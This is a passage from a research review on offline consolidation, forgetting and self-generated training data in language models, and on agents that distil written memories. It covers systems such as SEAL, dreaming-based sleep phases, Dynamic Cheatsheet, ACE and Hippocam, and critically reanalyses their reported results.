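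Joshi and colleagues also compared tuned supervised training with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers with guidance from a copy of itself that can see the supplied answer. On chemistry questions, supervised training gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 to forgetting, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On questions from the American bar exam, self-distillation still gained more than supervised training, 18.5 points compared with 7.3, when the researchers allowed no more than three points of forgetting.

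Training a model on its own answers seems less sensitive to badly chosen settings than supervised fine-tuning, and sometimes better even with good ones. With the right settings, though, supervised fine-tuning need not cause much forgetting on many tasks.

Models also forget during reinforcement learning. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, point out that a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts succeed or all fail. Problems it has mastered therefore stop contributing to training, and later updates can erode the skill, even though the set of problems never changes.

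To isolate this effect, they saved the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and trained two fresh copies of the model on them, one in the original order and one in random order. On competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, the copy trained in the original order ended an average of 7.9 points below its best performance on each problem, while the shuffled copy ended 3.6 points below. The shuffled copy solved 26.0 per cent of problems on a single attempt and 59.4 per cent within 64 attempts, compared with 23.2 and 51.9 per cent for the other copy. A real run cannot shuffle answers the model has not yet produced, but replaying earlier successful answers also reduced forgetting.

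### Scores that cannot register improvement

Most of these experiments measure how much of an old ability survives, and some of their scores leave no room for it to grow. If $P_{T,i}$ is accuracy on task $i$ after the last of $T$ tasks, and $P_i^*$ is the best accuracy on it at any stage since the model learned it, Lai and colleagues measure forgetting as

$$\text{FM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(P_{T,i} - P_i^*\right).$$

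The best accuracy can be the final one, so the measure never exceeds zero. A model that ended with its highest accuracy yet on an old task would score the same as one that had only kept its earlier accuracy.

Other scores can improve, but the gain may come from new training data. Lai and colleagues' model improved on MMMU after training on seven new datasets, so this is not evidence that reorganising old knowledge helped. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning restored part of an ability that supervised fine-tuning had damaged, but the model generally did not surpass its best earlier version.

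Tadros and colleagues' sleep phase used no new examples, and it too mainly restored knowledge that later training had hidden. A network trained on photographs of two sets of bird species, one set after the other, scored 5 per cent on the first set and 95 per cent on the second. With a sleep phase after each set, it scored 63 and 45 per cent, so the loss on the newer set offset most of the gain on the older one.

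Shen and colleagues' shuffled run comes closer to showing a benefit from reorganisation, because both copies trained on the same answers and the shuffled copy solved more problems. But that copy received the answers in a better order from the start, rather than learning them and then improving by going over them again.

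## Experiments on offline reprocessing in language models

A direct test of reorganisation is to let a language model rework a text it has already seen and check whether it can then do something new. A model that learns a fact in one form often cannot use it in another, although it can do so easily when the fact is in its context. Reworking the text might repair this weakness.

### Facts that a model can use in only one direction

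Suppose a model trains on "Plato taught Aristotle", followed by the question "Who did Plato teach?". In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) predict that it can later answer both this question and "Who taught Aristotle?" if the sentence is in its context. They predict that without the sentence, it can still answer the first question but generally not the second, a failure researchers call the reversal curse.

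The term "latent learning" comes from old experiments with rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when they returned hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right places. They had learned where the food and water were before they needed either. Lampinen and colleagues argue that training a network's weights often fails to produce this kind of learning, because the weights store information in a form suited to the current task.

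The experiments used transformers trained from scratch. One model learned thousands of codebooks, each of which replaces 40 symbols with others. Some entries appeared in the codebooks but never in the encoding exercises. After training, the model could recite these entries and could encode with them when the codebook was in its context, but it scored close to zero when it had to encode with them from memory. A model that received the right codebook in its context, mixed with irrelevant documents, did very well on the same test.

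The researchers chose the right list themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a system could find it. The model also had to learn how to use retrieved text. When the training data contained no documents that stated a fact and then used it, retrieval brought accuracy to only about 6 per cent on the codebooks and 12 per cent on a test of reversals.

These models had no earlier training and no help from another model, so their correct answers are derived knowledge. But they derived this knowledge when they were given the question, much as the REMERGE model does, rather than offline.

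Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that a model can also draw such conclusions in advance. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of two groups of invented celebrities. The name always came before the description for one group, but the training data included both orders for the other. Given a description from the first group and four possible names, the model was almost always wrong, although guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Part of the failure was a learned bias, because the model preferred names that had followed a description in training. The model was nearly perfect when it had the whole dataset in its context.

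The researchers then prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each sentence and to draw inferences across documents, and added its output to the training data. After fine-tuning on the larger set, Gemini did about as well as it had with everything in context. The method also worked with nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", which no earlier training could have covered.

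This is the clearest evidence so far that offline reprocessing can give a language model derived knowledge. Every fact needed for the answers was already in the training text, and the model's earlier training supplied only the general ability to reverse a statement. However, the prompt included examples of reversals, which in effect showed the model which conclusions the test would require. An agent reviewing its log at night would not have that hint. *Latent learning* argues more generally that offline methods require predicting which questions will matter, whereas retrieval can happen after a question is asked.

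### Training a model to write its own study notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write better fine-tuning material for itself. Their method, SEAL, has one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of some of its implications, called a self-edit. The software fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the text.

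The outer loop is reinforcement learning. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits, and the software tries each one on a separate copy of the model. The model is then trained to imitate the self-edit that improves the answers most. After two rounds, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on other passages. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage.

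| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, so the model needed the information in another form. Training on implications the model had written itself raised the score by 6.2 points for single passages and by 8.8 points for 200 passages together. The gain came from derived knowledge, because the passage was the only source of new evidence and the model already had it. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes a self-edit as moving information from the passage into the weights.

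For single passages, GPT-4.1's implications added 6.6 points more than the model's own, and this extra gain comes from another model's training. SEAL closed the gap without GPT-4.1, but its reward depended on reference questions and answers about the training passages, which taught the model what sort of notes prepare it for such questions. An agent's log does not come with reference questions and answers, but Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context.

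SEAL is slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate each self-edit, and the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

In many of these experiments, a stronger model writes the training text. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph, which identifies the people, places and concepts in a set of documents and prompts GPT-4 to write about how they are related. GPT-4 produced 455 million tokens from 1.3 million tokens of source text. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), training a smaller model on this text gave it 80 per cent of the improvement it would have got from access to the sources.

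The trained model answered questions about the sources better than GPT-4 did without access to them, so it had learned more than GPT-4's existing knowledge. The information came from the documents, but GPT-4 inferred the connections, so the experiment cannot show how much the smaller model could have derived alone. *Synthetic continued pretraining* leaves that question to later work.

### Knowledge seeding and dreaming

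*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) builds on SEAL and adds a stage to protect what the model has learned. The model contains a chain of blocks that update at different rates, for example every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. A fast block picks up new information quickly but soon overwrites it, so the first stage of sleep, knowledge seeding, copies the information into a slower block before it is lost.

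When a fast block is due for an update, the software calculates its new weights but does not yet apply them. It then sets up two versions of the model. The teacher is the current model, while the student has the fast block's new weights and a small additional module in the slower block. The software trains only this module until the student behaves like the teacher. It then applies the update, keeps the new module and clears the temporary modules in the fast block for reuse.

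Part of the training compares the student's word probabilities with the teacher's on text that the student writes. In another part, the teacher writes a text, the software cuts it off at a random point, and the student continues it. If $z$ is the number of edits needed to turn the student's continuation into the teacher's, and $L$ is the length of the longer one, the reward is

$$r = \gamma\, r_{\text{sem}} + (1-\gamma)\left(1 - \frac{z}{L}\right).$$

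Here $r_{\text{sem}}$ is 1 if the two continuations mean the same thing and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between meaning and wording. The wording term drops to zero if $z$ is above a threshold. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a 20-token continuation that has the right meaning but needs four edits scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

The student learns to reproduce what the teacher already does, so this stage is designed to preserve knowledge. The second stage, dreaming, is meant to improve the model. It follows SEAL, with two changes. First, while the model writes its synthetic texts, or "dreams", the software also switches on a randomly chosen module so that unrelated knowledge can mix in. Second, the software discards most of the dreams, keeping a few random ones and those that score highest on a measure based on the training gradient. As in SEAL, it then fine-tunes a separate copy of the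 model on each remaining dream and rewards the dreams that improve the copy's answers.

In the test with 200 passages, the full system answered 46.2 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 36.2 per cent without dreaming. Ordinary fine-tuning on the passages reached 32.0 per cent, and the untrained base model reached 31.9 per cent. The memory design therefore accounts for about four points of the improvement and dreaming for ten.

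Most of the benefit of dreaming probably comes from what it shares with SEAL, which scored 43.2 per cent in the same comparison. Removing the random module lowered the full system's score from 46.2 to 44.7 per cent, a difference of about 15 of the 974 questions. Behrouz and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between runs, and SEAL's score differs by 0.6 points between the two papers. On a set of visual puzzles, the full system succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts and SEAL in 72.5 per cent, a difference of three attempts out of 40 (five at each of eight puzzles).

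The ten points gained from dreaming reflect derived knowledge, with the same qualification as for SEAL. Behrouz and colleagues describe sleep as a period without external input, but the model dreams with the passage in its context, and the reward depends on outside questions. By the data processing inequality, the dreams themselves cannot add evidence about what the passage describes.

Their results in mathematics are harder to classify. Knowledge seeding raised Qwen3-8B's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 73.8 to 79.2 per cent. The teacher in this method can have information that the student lacks. In OPSD, a closely related method that reached 76.6 per cent, that information is a verified solution. If the teacher in knowledge seeding also has verified solutions, the gain includes new evidence.

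### A test of distorted replay

The idea that mixing in unrelated material should help resembles Erik Hoel's 2021 proposal in neuroscience that dreams distort the day's experience so that the brain does not overfit to it. *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) tested this idea on Claude Opus 5.5, which rewrote a text memory every night for ten simulated days while its weights stayed the same. Before each rewrite, the software corrupted 5 to 40 per cent of the day's messages, either with plausible wrong details or with text from *Moby-Dick*.

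To measure transfer, Zou hid facts about the user in the conversations. One user, for example, never had more than about 15 minutes at a time, so a good assistant would split a new task into short parts. With clean rewriting, the agent acted on 53 per cent of these facts in tasks unlike the original conversations. With corruption, it acted on 36 to 44 per cent. No kind or amount of corruption did better than clean rewriting, but the results varied widely between the three conversation histories, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from corruption.

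Wrong details in 40 per cent of messages also lowered recall from 76 to 60 per cent, because the agent stored them as facts. The *Moby-Dick* text had no consistent effect on recall. In the one *Moby-Dick* run whose memory Zou examined, the agent had left out the novel and written 112 notes marking content as corrupted.

Zou suggests that the agent's ability to apply the facts came from its original training. A model trained on so much text can recognise a strange passage and ignore it, whereas Hoel's theory concerns a learner whose knowledge comes mainly from its own daily experience. The experiment is therefore good evidence against distorting a current agent's notes, but weak evidence about brains.

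### Discovery by Dreaming: the fine-tuning experiments

In *Discovery by Dreaming*, Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026) challenge Mumuni and Mumuni's claim. They argue that the main purpose of consolidation is discovery, and that combining knowledge from different domains adds value while going over material from a single domain adds nothing. They base this on two systems, one that fine-tunes a language model and one that searches a store of scientific claims.

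In the first system, DREAMS, one copy of a model trains with additional consolidation data and another trains without it. These data include paraphrases of earlier examples, alternative answers, difficult edge cases and, in the main experiments, material that links different fields. Training uses LoRA, which adjusts small matrices whose rank determines how many numbers can change. The table gives the average gain from the consolidation data.

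| Model | Rank | Runs | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 5 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 5 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 192 | 5 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 5 | +5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 512 | 3 | +6.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 128 | 3 | +0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 256 | 2 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 128 | 3 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 256 | 3 | −0.7 |

The only clearly significant gain was 5.64 points at rank 256, and it appeared in all five runs. At rank 128, there was no effect in matched tests on three models. Zahn and colleagues conclude that a model needs enough capacity before it can combine domains. But the larger models did not benefit at rank 256 either, and training the 70-billion-parameter model for longer did not help. Those tests could have missed an effect smaller than about five points.

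The gain is also fragile. It appeared after 141 training steps but was not significant at 170, 200, 230, 260 or 282 steps. At rank 256, another small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, gained 2.6 points on average, while Mistral-7B lost 4.3. When a different language model graded the answers, the main result fell from 5.64 to 3.54 points. About 2.2 of the original 5.64 points came from fewer answers getting stuck in repetition.

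Zahn and colleagues offer two main pieces of evidence that links between domains caused the gain. The gain was only 1.74 points when they paired the material at random, and it was largest, at 10.3 points, on a group of tasks that they describe as requiring transfer across domains. But their printed example from this group is a polite request for help that ends in "hi", and any friendly reply would pass. In another control, replacing or inserting words at a rate of 50 per cent left the average gain almost unchanged, at 5.52 points, which would be surprising if the model were learning specific connections from the text.

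The argument most needs evidence that cross-domain material helps under conditions where new single-domain material does not, and nobody has shown this either. Zahn and colleagues tested single-domain consolidation at rank 128, where cross-domain consolidation also failed. At rank 256, their single-domain control used the same training data as the baseline, so its result had to be exactly zero.

The largest gain was 14.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although the consolidation data was unrelated to them. Accuracy on this test was lower at rank 256 than at rank 128, so the heavier fine-tuning had damaged the model. The gain most likely arose because the more varied data limited this damage. That would be useful, but it would be better retention rather than discovery. Any remaining gain could also come from new evidence, because the linking material contained text that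 the baseline model never saw.

### Discovery by Dreaming: the store of claims

The other system, Sapience, stores scientific findings as short claims. To consolidate them, it prompts Claude Sonnet to look for mechanisms shared by claims from different fields. In one example, findings about drugs and materials both involve parts that bind cooperatively once they pass a threshold. Zahn is affiliated with Sapience Labs/CoreTx, the company behind the system, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

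A language model judged whether the resulting connections were genuine. It accepted all five real pairs of fields but at most one of five pairs that the researchers had scrambled, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The judge therefore does not accept everything, but its verdicts do not show that consolidation across fields works better than the alternatives. It found connections in 100 per cent of cases after replay, whether across fields or within one, and in 93 per cent when Claude simply read the claims together. Zahn and colleagues have withdrawn their earlier headline figure for this system, along with several large gains from single fine-tuning runs.

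They now rely partly on the finding that the claims they connect are further apart in embedding space than pairs of claims from a single field. But claims from different fields would usually be further apart whether or not they were really connected. They also report that 35 well-known historical links between fields rank far above random pairs of fields in similarity, but acknowledge that Claude may have read about those discoveries in training and be recalling them.

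The discoveries also depend heavily on the model that does the reading. On 15 problems that called for a new connection, the smallest Claude model produced no connections that the judge considered both genuine and new, the middle one produced four, and the largest produced eight. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from another model's training.

A less prominent experiment with a store of records gives better evidence of derived knowledge. Its questions required combining many records, for example to count distinct items or identify a trend, and a fixed rule scored the answers. With search alone, 34.4 per cent of answers were correct, and adding a consolidation step raised this to 52.2 per cent. However, the records were artificial and the answering model was deliberately weak. With real documents, better search and a more capable model, consolidation made no difference. In the first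 test, consolidation had meant that the weak model did not have to do the counting itself, which is a form of reuse. The benefit on questions that crossed domains was not significant.

Zahn and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that consolidation within one domain cannot help. For two domains $D_A$ and $D_B$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they propose that the gain $G$ satisfies

$$G \leq I(D_A; D_B \mid \theta) - \text{red}(D_A;\theta) - \text{red}(D_B;\theta),$$

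where $\text{red}(D;\theta)$ is the information about a domain that the weights already contain. If both domains are the same domain $D$, the first term becomes $H(D \mid \theta)$, the uncertainty that remains. They then set $\text{red}(D;\theta)$ equal to $H(D \mid \theta)$, which makes the limit zero or negative.

But the information a model already has about a domain need not equal the uncertainty that remains. If the weights contain 2 bits about a domain and 10 bits of uncertainty remain, the formula gives a limit of 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 bits, so a gain is possible. Zahn and colleagues present the argument as an informal interpretation and list the equality of these two quantities among its assumptions. SEAL's results also count against the conclusion, because a model that wrote out the implications of a single passage answered more questions about it correctly, with no second domain involved.

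## Experiments on agents that keep written memories

An agent that keeps written memories can learn from experience without changing its weights. A model usually writes these notes by condensing something longer, and many agents rewrite them after every task. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that this rewriting often does harm, even when the notes are based on good experience.

### The write, distil and retrieve loop

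Most of these agents work in a loop. The software logs what the agent sees and does as it attempts a task. A language model, often the same one that runs the agent, then reads the log and writes a lesson based on it. The software stores the lesson and adds some or all of the stored lessons to the agent's context when a later task begins.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, applied this loop to agents that use websites. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, a model extracts routines from the log and replaces specific details with blanks, so an order for dry cat food yields a routine for finding any product by name. Routines can build on each other. One agent learned to find a place on a map by its name, then used that as the first part of a routine for finding a zip code. On WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, GPT-4 completed 35.5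 per cent with these routines, compared with 23.5 per cent for the best earlier agent without human-written routines. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Agent Workflow Memory learns only from successes, whereas a later system, ReasoningBank, also learns from failures.

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, had a model keep a compact memory of strategies and code and revise it after every problem. If $M_i$ is the memory before problem $x_i$, the basic version works in two steps:

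$$\tilde{y}_i = \text{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \text{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i).$$

The model first produces an answer $\tilde{y}_i$, then updates the memory without seeing the correct answer. It retains information from earlier problems only through $M_i$, so if one revision drops a detail, later revisions cannot recover it from those problems.

The most striking gain was in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o solved 10 per cent of these puzzles without memory and 99 per cent with a version of the system that also looks up similar past problems. Early on, it wrote a short program that tries every combination, which it then reused. With the same instructions but an empty memory, it solved 19 per cent.

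This is reuse of derived knowledge, since every answer can be worked out by arithmetic and the program contains no new evidence. The gain also depended on the model finding something worth storing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand, and its score rose only from 12 to 14 per cent.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which introduced the ACE system, describes how a model that has to rewrite its whole memory tends to shrink it to a short, uninformative summary, which the paper calls context collapse. ACE instead keeps a detailed "playbook" of separate items. One model proposes items and another adds or edits them. In a comparison in *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ACE raised the success rate on household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home, from 78.4 to 97.8 per cent.

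All these gains are measured against an agent with no memory. An agent's log of a website contains new evidence, such as where the site lists past orders, and the agent might have benefited just as much from rereading the log. To find out what distillation adds, researchers have to compare agents given the distilled lessons with agents given the original logs.

### Losing the ability to solve familiar puzzles

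Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, made that comparison. Their main test, ARC-AGI Stream, uses puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting objects, such as taking the largest or those inside a frame, with one of seven operations, such as recolouring or mirroring them. The model sees example grids before and after the change and writes a program that makes the change. Because the researchers generate the puzzles, they know which rule each one uses and can give the agent a correct solution.

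One experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model worked through them repeatedly, updating its notes after each puzzle with the correct solution available. By the tenth round, it solved only 10 of the 19, or 53 per cent. When it instead consolidated all the solutions in a single update, it still solved 100 per cent, although an appendix gives 18 of 19. The paper's abstract gives 54 per cent as the failure rate, but the body gives about that figure as the success rate.

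The fall from 100 per cent overstates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved, and some of those successes were probably lucky. When they repeated the comparison ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0 per cent after a single update and 55.8 per cent after repeated updates, a gap of about 14 points, which is much smaller than in the original run.

A broader test used all 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. The model's average accuracy was 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 per cent after one round of consolidation and 38.5 per cent after ten rounds.

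GPT-5.4's average fell only slightly after the first round, but the notes had made most puzzles easier for it while causing it to fail a third of them every time. It failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83 per cent of the time to average 55.1 per cent overall. Without memory, it can't have averaged more than about 63 per cent on those 22, because it had solved each of the other 11 at least half the time. After ten rounds, it failed 13 puzzles in every run and solved the remaining 20 only about 64 per cent of the time.

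Zhang and colleagues found a similar rise and fall elsewhere. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent using Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.64 after learning from 8 examples but only 0.20 after 128, the same score as it got with no memory. In ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined until the test ended at 100 updates.

### Agents that manage their own notes

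A more capable agent might avoid the problem if it could organise its memory freely. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control over their notes, including the ability to inspect, revise and delete them, and tested the models on 50 puzzles at intervals. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
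| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Some decline from a model's best score is to be expected even if its notes stay equally good, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. With 50 puzzles, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points. This is an objection to the emphasis Zhang and colleagues place on every model having fallen from its best score. It also applies to their tests of seven published memory systems, where they again measured the drop from the peak.

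Comparing the final scores with the scores without memory avoids this bias. Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points higher, GLM 5.2 ended where it began, and the other two each ended 10 points lower. The average across the four fell from 42 to 39 per cent. The 400 updates therefore brought no average improvement, but the 3-point drop is only weak evidence that managing their own notes left the agents worse off.

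The length of the notes does not seem to explain the decline. When the researchers padded the context with irrelevant puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points.

### How a useful lesson goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. The first is wrong grouping, in which the model merges experiences that need different rules. In one run, GPT-5.4 made ten passes through 19 puzzles from all six families and ended with a single strategy, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. The model then applied this strategy to a puzzle that only required it to erase every object of a certain colour. It produced an empty grid and failed all ten tests, whereas it passed all ten without memory.

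Zhang and colleagues found that a model wrote worse notes from batches that mixed several kinds of task than from batches of one kind, apparently because it wrote one rule to cover them all. In contrast, mixing tasks helps a neural network in training, as it did in the example of canaries and penguins.

A lesson can also lose the condition under which it applies. In an ALFWorld experiment, GPT-5.4 condensed 768 successful runs into ten notes. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, then rewrote the notes 200 times, taking in six more runs each time. After 20 rewrites, the notes contained sensible advice for tasks that involve looking at an object in light: take the object to the desklamp, switch the lamp on and examine it there. After 200 rewrites, 21 of the 38 notes contained a version of "always illuminate targets with the desklamp during planning and fetching".

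Only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved examining something in light, but the notes no longer limited the advice about lamps to tasks that need one. That advice doesn't help an agent looking for a mug to wash. The notes had also lost useful details, such as the fact that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. With these notes, the largest of the three test models solved 22 of the 48 tasks, against 41 with GPT-5.4's original ten notes and 19 with none.

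In WebShop, the researchers tested the effect of a single bad note by deleting it. The note was an instruction to go on to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no criteria for what counted as suitable or when to give up. Without it, GPT-5.4-mini completed 14 of 50 purchases perfectly instead of 7, and GPT-5-mini completed 23 instead of 18. Both agents turned fewer than half as many pages. These are single runs, but the change in behavior is what one would expect if the note had been hurting performance. The notes were based on 128 shopping trips that had all earned perfect scores, so the bad note did not result from bad experience.

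Other notes became too vague to use. GPT-5-mini saw a puzzle about recolouring the largest object and rewrote its memory 50 times. The first version mentioned size, but the last referred only to the "maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute". Bernecker and Grundmann's point about forgetting applies here, since the vaguer statement is less likely to be false, but the agent can no longer tell from it what to measure. The desklamp note instead became less accurate, because without its condition it covered more cases and was wrong in most of them.

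Rewriting can also make a lesson look better supported than it is. ExpeL, another memory system, counts votes for each rule. Its top rule began as specific advice about examining one object with another, and repeated edits turned it into advice to "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal". The final version had 99 votes, but about 80 of them were for earlier versions with different content. An agent that trusted rules according to their vote counts would trust this one most, even though it hardly helps the agent choose between actions.

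The remaining cause is overfitting to a narrow stream of experience. When all the recent puzzles came from one family, the notes still worked for exact repeats but failed on simple variations. ACE produced a similar note in ALFWorld, an instruction to finish heating tasks by putting the mug in a cabinet, although the correct destination could also be a countertop or a shelf.

### Comparing lessons with the episodes behind them

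Zhang and colleagues varied what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes, to find out which part of the process causes the damage. The model updated its notes after every puzzle, and after 400 updates they tested it on other puzzles from the same families.

| What the agent keeps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.6 |
| Notes that it rewrites | 43.2 |
| Notes that it only adds to, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
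| Notes that it adds to or deletes but never edits | 64.0 |
| Notes that it only adds to, without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Past puzzles with solutions in words | 70.4 |
| Past puzzles with solutions in code | 76.6 |

Editing old notes caused much of the harm, while deleting some of them helped. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between the best notes (70.0) and episodes with working code (76.6) to information lost when the model first distils a lesson. Distillation may explain less of the gap than they suggest, because episodes with solutions in words scored only 70.4. The higher score could come from having working code to copy.

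If so, writing a lesson once loses little, and most of the loss comes from the model's later changes to it. But hiding the old notes did not help when the model updated its notes after every eight puzzles instead of after each one. Hiding them also let duplicates build up until the notes no longer fitted in the context.

Raw episodes also did well on ALFWorld. Over four repeats, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52 per cent of tasks without memory and 91 per cent with all its past episodes in context. It completed 75 per cent with ACE, 69 per cent with Agent Workflow Memory and 57 per cent with Dynamic Cheatsheet. Results were more mixed on AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated phone apps, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74 per cent with ACE and at most 70 per cent with past episodes.

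The "raw" episodes in these two tests were summaries, because a model had condensed each run separately before storing it. The tests therefore compared summaries of single episodes with lessons merged across many. Their results are further evidence that merging and rewriting do more harm than the initial condensing.

Zhang and colleagues also let agents choose at each step on ARC-AGI Stream whether to retain an episode, delete an entry or consolidate episodes into a lesson. The agents quickly filled the space for episodes and wrote few lessons. According to the paper's abstract, these agents were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate every time, but the ten-run results don't show such a large difference. With an update after every puzzle, agents that could choose scored 49.0 per cent and those forced to consolidate scored 43.2 per cent. With updates after every 8 or 32 puzzles,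 the agents forced to consolidate scored slightly higher.

The evidence that the episodes themselves matter is stronger. Agents kept nearly all the benefit of memory when they could read only their episodes, but did no better than without memory when they could read only their lessons. Agents that were not allowed to consolidate did at least as well as those that could choose whether to consolidate.

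Waiting before consolidating also helped. Forced consolidation reached 59.0 per cent when the model received 32 puzzles at a time, probably because this made related puzzles easier to group. Go-CLS also predicts that unselective consolidation does harm, but there the harm comes from learning noise, whereas the solutions in this experiment were correct.

Part of the damage came from how heavily the model relied on its notes. An automatic search for better instructions raised accuracy with badly degraded notes from 47.9 to 66.3 per cent. The best instructions told the model to infer the rule from the examples first and to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint. This works well for puzzles that come with examples to check against, but many tasks don't provide any.

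### Knowledge that grows as episodes fade

Zeng and colleagues report much better results from Hippocam, an agent that consolidates its history as it works. Their study overlaps enough with Zhang and colleagues' to compare the two, although they did not design it to test Zhang and colleagues' findings.

Hippocam's software divides work into nested purposes, so that finding a mug, for example, is part of putting a clean mug in a cabinet. When the agent achieves or abandons a purpose, a model condenses the messages about it into a short account of the results, the evidence and any instructive failures. As these accounts accumulate, another model condenses the older ones into a narrative of what the agent did and a separate list of facts it learned.

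The narrative becomes coarser each time. The model may merge facts or revise them in light of later results, but it is instructed not to shorten them. The original messages stay in storage after a summary replaces them, and the agent can open the summary to see what it was made from.

Hippocam also learned a lesson about the desklamp. The lesson began as a concrete procedure and gained support as the procedure worked for other objects and differently worded instructions. Later versions kept the lesson but no longer listed the objects. Meanwhile, Hippocam reduced its account of how the agent had put away a remote control to an entry in a list of completed tasks, and then dropped the details from the narrative.

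Zeng and colleagues compared Hippocam with six other memory systems, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the main model for all seven. The table shows percentage scores for Hippocam, ACE and the same model without memory.

| Test | No memory | ACE | Hippocam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 78.4 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Science tasks (ScienceWorld) | 66.9 | 91.9 | 81.9 |
| Medical diagnosis and tool choice (StreamBench) | 69.0 | 75.0 | 81.7 |
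| Science tasks after household experience only | 48.8 | 62.7 | 78.9 |
| Questions about long conversations (LoCoMo) | – | 22.5 | 77.6 |
| Questions about facts that changed (MemoryAgentBench) | – | 0.0 | 71.7 |

ACE did best on the science tasks but got every answerable question about the conversations wrong. It scored only on unanswerable questions, where declining to answer was correct. A playbook of strategies can evidently leave out facts that someone later asks about.

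Hippocam's accuracy also did not decline with experience on StreamBench. Its accuracy at choosing tools rose from 76.0 per cent on the first 150 tasks to 81.3 per cent on the next 150, and at diagnosis from 87.3 to 98.7 per cent. The two halves contained different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the rise.

The added knowledge came mainly from new evidence. On StreamBench, the agent received the correct answer after every task. When it had just called a tool correctly, the next consolidation added information to 28.4 per cent of the facts about that tool. When there was no sign that the agent had used a fact, consolidation added information in 0.9 per cent of cases. The model is also instructed not to derive anything new when it condenses older history. Hippocam therefore fits Mumuni and Mumuni's claim well, since the agent learns from its work and consolidation organises what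 it has learned.

The evidence for "disuse" is weaker. The details of episodes fade, but 95.8 per cent of the facts with no sign of use passed through the next consolidation unchanged. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that these data do not establish that unused knowledge generally fades.

### Why the two studies differ

Hippocam keeps the original record and can reopen old messages. Switching off this ability lowered accuracy from 41 to 27 per cent on the longest version of the test about changing facts. Hippocam also protects facts from being shortened, which should make a lesson less likely to lose the condition under which it applies. Condensing memories separately for each purpose may prevent some of the wrong grouping that Zhang and colleagues observed, though nobody has tested this directly.

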